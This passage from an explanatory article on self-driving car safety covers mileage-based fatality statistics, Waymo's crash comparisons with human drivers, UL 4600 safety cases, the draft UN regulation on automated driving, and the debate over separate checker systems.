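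A conventional program can enforce part of this restriction by comparing the car's satellite position with a stored boundary, which needs no machine learning. Detecting the onset of fog or a flooded street is harder. The boundary restricts only the robotaxi, so a mapped street in San Francisco is still an open environment where anyone may step off the kerb. Restricting the area removes unfamiliar junctions, snow or high speeds from the hazard list, but leaves most roads unserved.

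### What miles without a death can show

If no conventional safety function limits the harm, the only way left to estimate it is to count deaths over the miles driven. Suppose deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. A company that has driven *n* miles without a death can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

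American roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to NHTSA's estimates. A fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower, and 500 million to show that its rate is less than half that.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had used such arithmetic in 2017 to reject mileage as evidence of safety. They wanted a thousandfold improvement on human drivers, which they roughly estimated would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate. They also pointed out that changing a line of the planning software could introduce a new fault, so the mileage count would have to restart.

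The first part of their objection has weakened, because a company can be much safer than human drivers without being a thousand times safer, and fleets have grown. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The second part still applies. Waymo's total in March was over 220 million miles (Quartz, 2026), which implies roughly 17 million more each month. At that rate, one software version would have to stay unchanged for well over a year to collect 250 million miles.

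Waymo's total also does not meet the condition of no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo, and another driver then struck and killed him. Press accounts did not blame the Waymo in either case, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. With two deaths, the upper limit becomes 6.3/*n*, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, nearly double the national average. The best estimate, 0.7, is below the average, but the numbers are still too small to show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile.

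### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide clearer evidence. Waymo compares its cars' crash record with that of human drivers in the same cities, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
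| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. The true average could be almost nine, with the count lower by chance, but that would still be a reduction of 85 per cent. However, Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it has not obtained the report in time, so with only three events, a few missing reports would matter.

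The benchmark for injuries includes a correction for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers that are not reported to the police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo also adjusts the benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive. San Francisco's adjusted rate of 6.71 is more than three times that of Phoenix, and the city accounts for over half of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts, so an error in its rate would distort the total. In Los Angeles, where the improvement is smallest, Waymo still reports 65 per cent fewer injury crashes.

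The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 per cent and those involving pedestrians by 93 per cent, but front-to-rear crashes between vehicles fell by only 48 per cent, the smallest reduction of any type listed. The counts are equally consistent with the concern that automated cars brake when drivers behind do not expect it and with the fact that a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

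Outsiders can check some of this, because Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA and publishes the list of reports it used. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also studied liability claims, which depend on who has to pay. Over 25.3 million miles, they found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Because Waymo employees were among the researchers, the study is more a check against a second data source than an independent audit. In 2025 the newsletter *Understanding AI* reviewed 45 of the most serious crashes and judged that Waymo was not to blame in a large majority, though it had to rely mainly on Waymo's own descriptions.

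Analysts quoted by Quartz object that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence about driving at high speed. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a robotaxi could beat it while doing worse than an attentive driver in situations that such a driver finds easy.

Despite these objections, it is implausible that Waymo's cars injure people as often as human drivers do on the same streets. A reduction of 82 per cent over 271 million miles is large enough that the estimate could be well off and the cars would still injure people less often. This is good evidence for this fleet in these cities, but not for another company's network. Nor can we use it to work out how much the validation layer contributes, because, as in the mines, all the safety measures were introduced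 together.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The robot cell's safety case could be short, covering only the hazardous event, the function that prevents it and the calculation of that function's failure rate. A robotaxi's safety case has to combine simulations, road tests, hazard analyses, checking layers and crash data, none of which would be sufficient alone.

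UL 4600 is the main standard for writing a safety case. The American standards organization UL first published it in 2020, based on a draft led by Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University. The standard requires claims about the whole vehicle and its surroundings, including the sensors, the training data, maintenance and people who misuse the car. It includes long lists of prompts to help developers avoid overlooking hazards. It also calls for independent assessment and for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show during operation whether an assumption in the safety case is false. For example, if the safety case relies on perception losing track of a pedestrian less than once in a million encounters, someone has to keep counting how often that happens in operation.

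UL 4600 does not set an acceptable crash rate, prescribe a road test or require a backstop of any SIL. A developer may include a backstop and use its failure rate as evidence. Without a backstop, the developer has to find other support for its safety claim, and the assessor has to decide whether that support is convincing. UL 4600 is voluntary, so a company can also write its safety case in some other way. Waymo (2025) published the criteria it uses to decide whether its system is ready for the road, but the company still makes that decision itself.

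In the survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) conclude that formal proofs of safety cannot yet be expected for complex driving networks. They recommend basing assurance on data throughout a system's life, with monitors that detect when road conditions drift from the training data. The safety case also needs new evidence whenever developers retrain the network.

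A long safety case can also hide weak reasoning. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. This is the main reason to insist on an assessor who does not work for the developer. It is also a reason to prefer a conventional safety function where one exists, because a calculation about a switch is easier to check than several thousand pages about a neural network.

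### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

WP.29, the UN forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, has been turning the same approach into law. Its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the forum for a vote planned for June.

The draft requires four kinds of evidence. The manufacturer must have a safety management system (the organization and procedures for finding and correcting hazards), which an authority audits. It must also submit a safety case. The authority then confirms selected claims through tests on tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service and report dangerous events. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, which is stricter than the average driver in Waymo's comparison but harder to measure because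 there are no separate crash statistics for such drivers.

Like UL 4600, the UN regulation does not require a manufacturer to provide a separate conventional function that limits harm when the learned driver fails. Unlike UL 4600, it lets a public authority refuse approval, and its reporting obligation continues after the sale. A regulation of this type takes effect at least six months after the UN formally notifies governments of its adoption, so in October 2026 it did not yet bind any manufacturer. It will apply only in countries that adopt it under a 1958 agreement, to which the United States and China do not belong. WP.29 has been preparing a parallel text for those countries, which will have no force until it passes into national law.

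### Doers and checkers

Koopman has long argued for dividing an automated car into a *doer* and a *checker*. The doer plans the drive and can be arbitrarily complex. The checker is simpler, decides whether each plan is safe, and is the part engineers develop to a high integrity level. When it rejects a plan, a second system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, because switching off the doer would leave the car without steering control. Koopman and Michael Wagner set out this division in 2016, using much the same reasoning as Simplex.

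Others expect more from improving the learned driving models. Vanhoucke's slides in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* present Waymo results in which driving models improve with model size, data and the computing power available on the road. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that some in the industry hope such progress will let newcomers catch up, and that competitors increasingly rely on single end-to-end networks. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, replied that even the largest models still hallucinate. Yet Waymo itself has replaced many specialized modules with a few large networks because hand-written assumptions about what matters on the road, the kind that largely make up a checker, proved brittle.

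The harm formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a learned driver makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance, and a checker with its own sensors covers 30 of them. Even if the checker catches all 30, 70 remain. Training that halves the errors leaves 50 without a checker, or 35 with one if it still covers 30 per cent of them. On a street, where coverage is low, improving the driver can therefore prevent more harm than any checker. In a robot cell with 99.9 per cent coverage, no realistic improvement in the network could match the light curtain.

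Coverage is low partly because checkers detect only the faults that their specification describes. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty route commands, such as driving through a restricted area. In 108 runs each, checkers that looked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults. A checker that also examined the route detected 59 per cent. Most of the faults were not dangerous, but a car driving past a barrier into a fire scene would be hard to detect for the same reason. A learned driver, unlike a checker, may handle a situation that nobody listed.

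Koopman's side has the better argument about evidence. Engineers can analyse a simple checker before the car goes on the road, and the analysis remains valid when developers retrain the doer. Developers have to demonstrate the halved error rate again after each update, and for deaths that takes hundreds of millions of miles. A developer that relies on the driver alone asks the public to accept the risk while it collects the proof. However, the checker has this advantage only if it has its own perception and is simple enough to analyse, and the layers that Waymo and probably NVIDIA use do not clearly meet both conditions.

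Developers could measure how much the checkers contribute using data they already have. Waymo could publish how often its validation layer rejects a trajectory, and replay the rejected trajectories in simulation to estimate how many would have ended in a crash. If the layer prevents many crashes, the case for giving it separate sensors is much stronger. If it prevents almost none, either the learned driver makes very few errors that the layer can recognize, or both are missing the same things.
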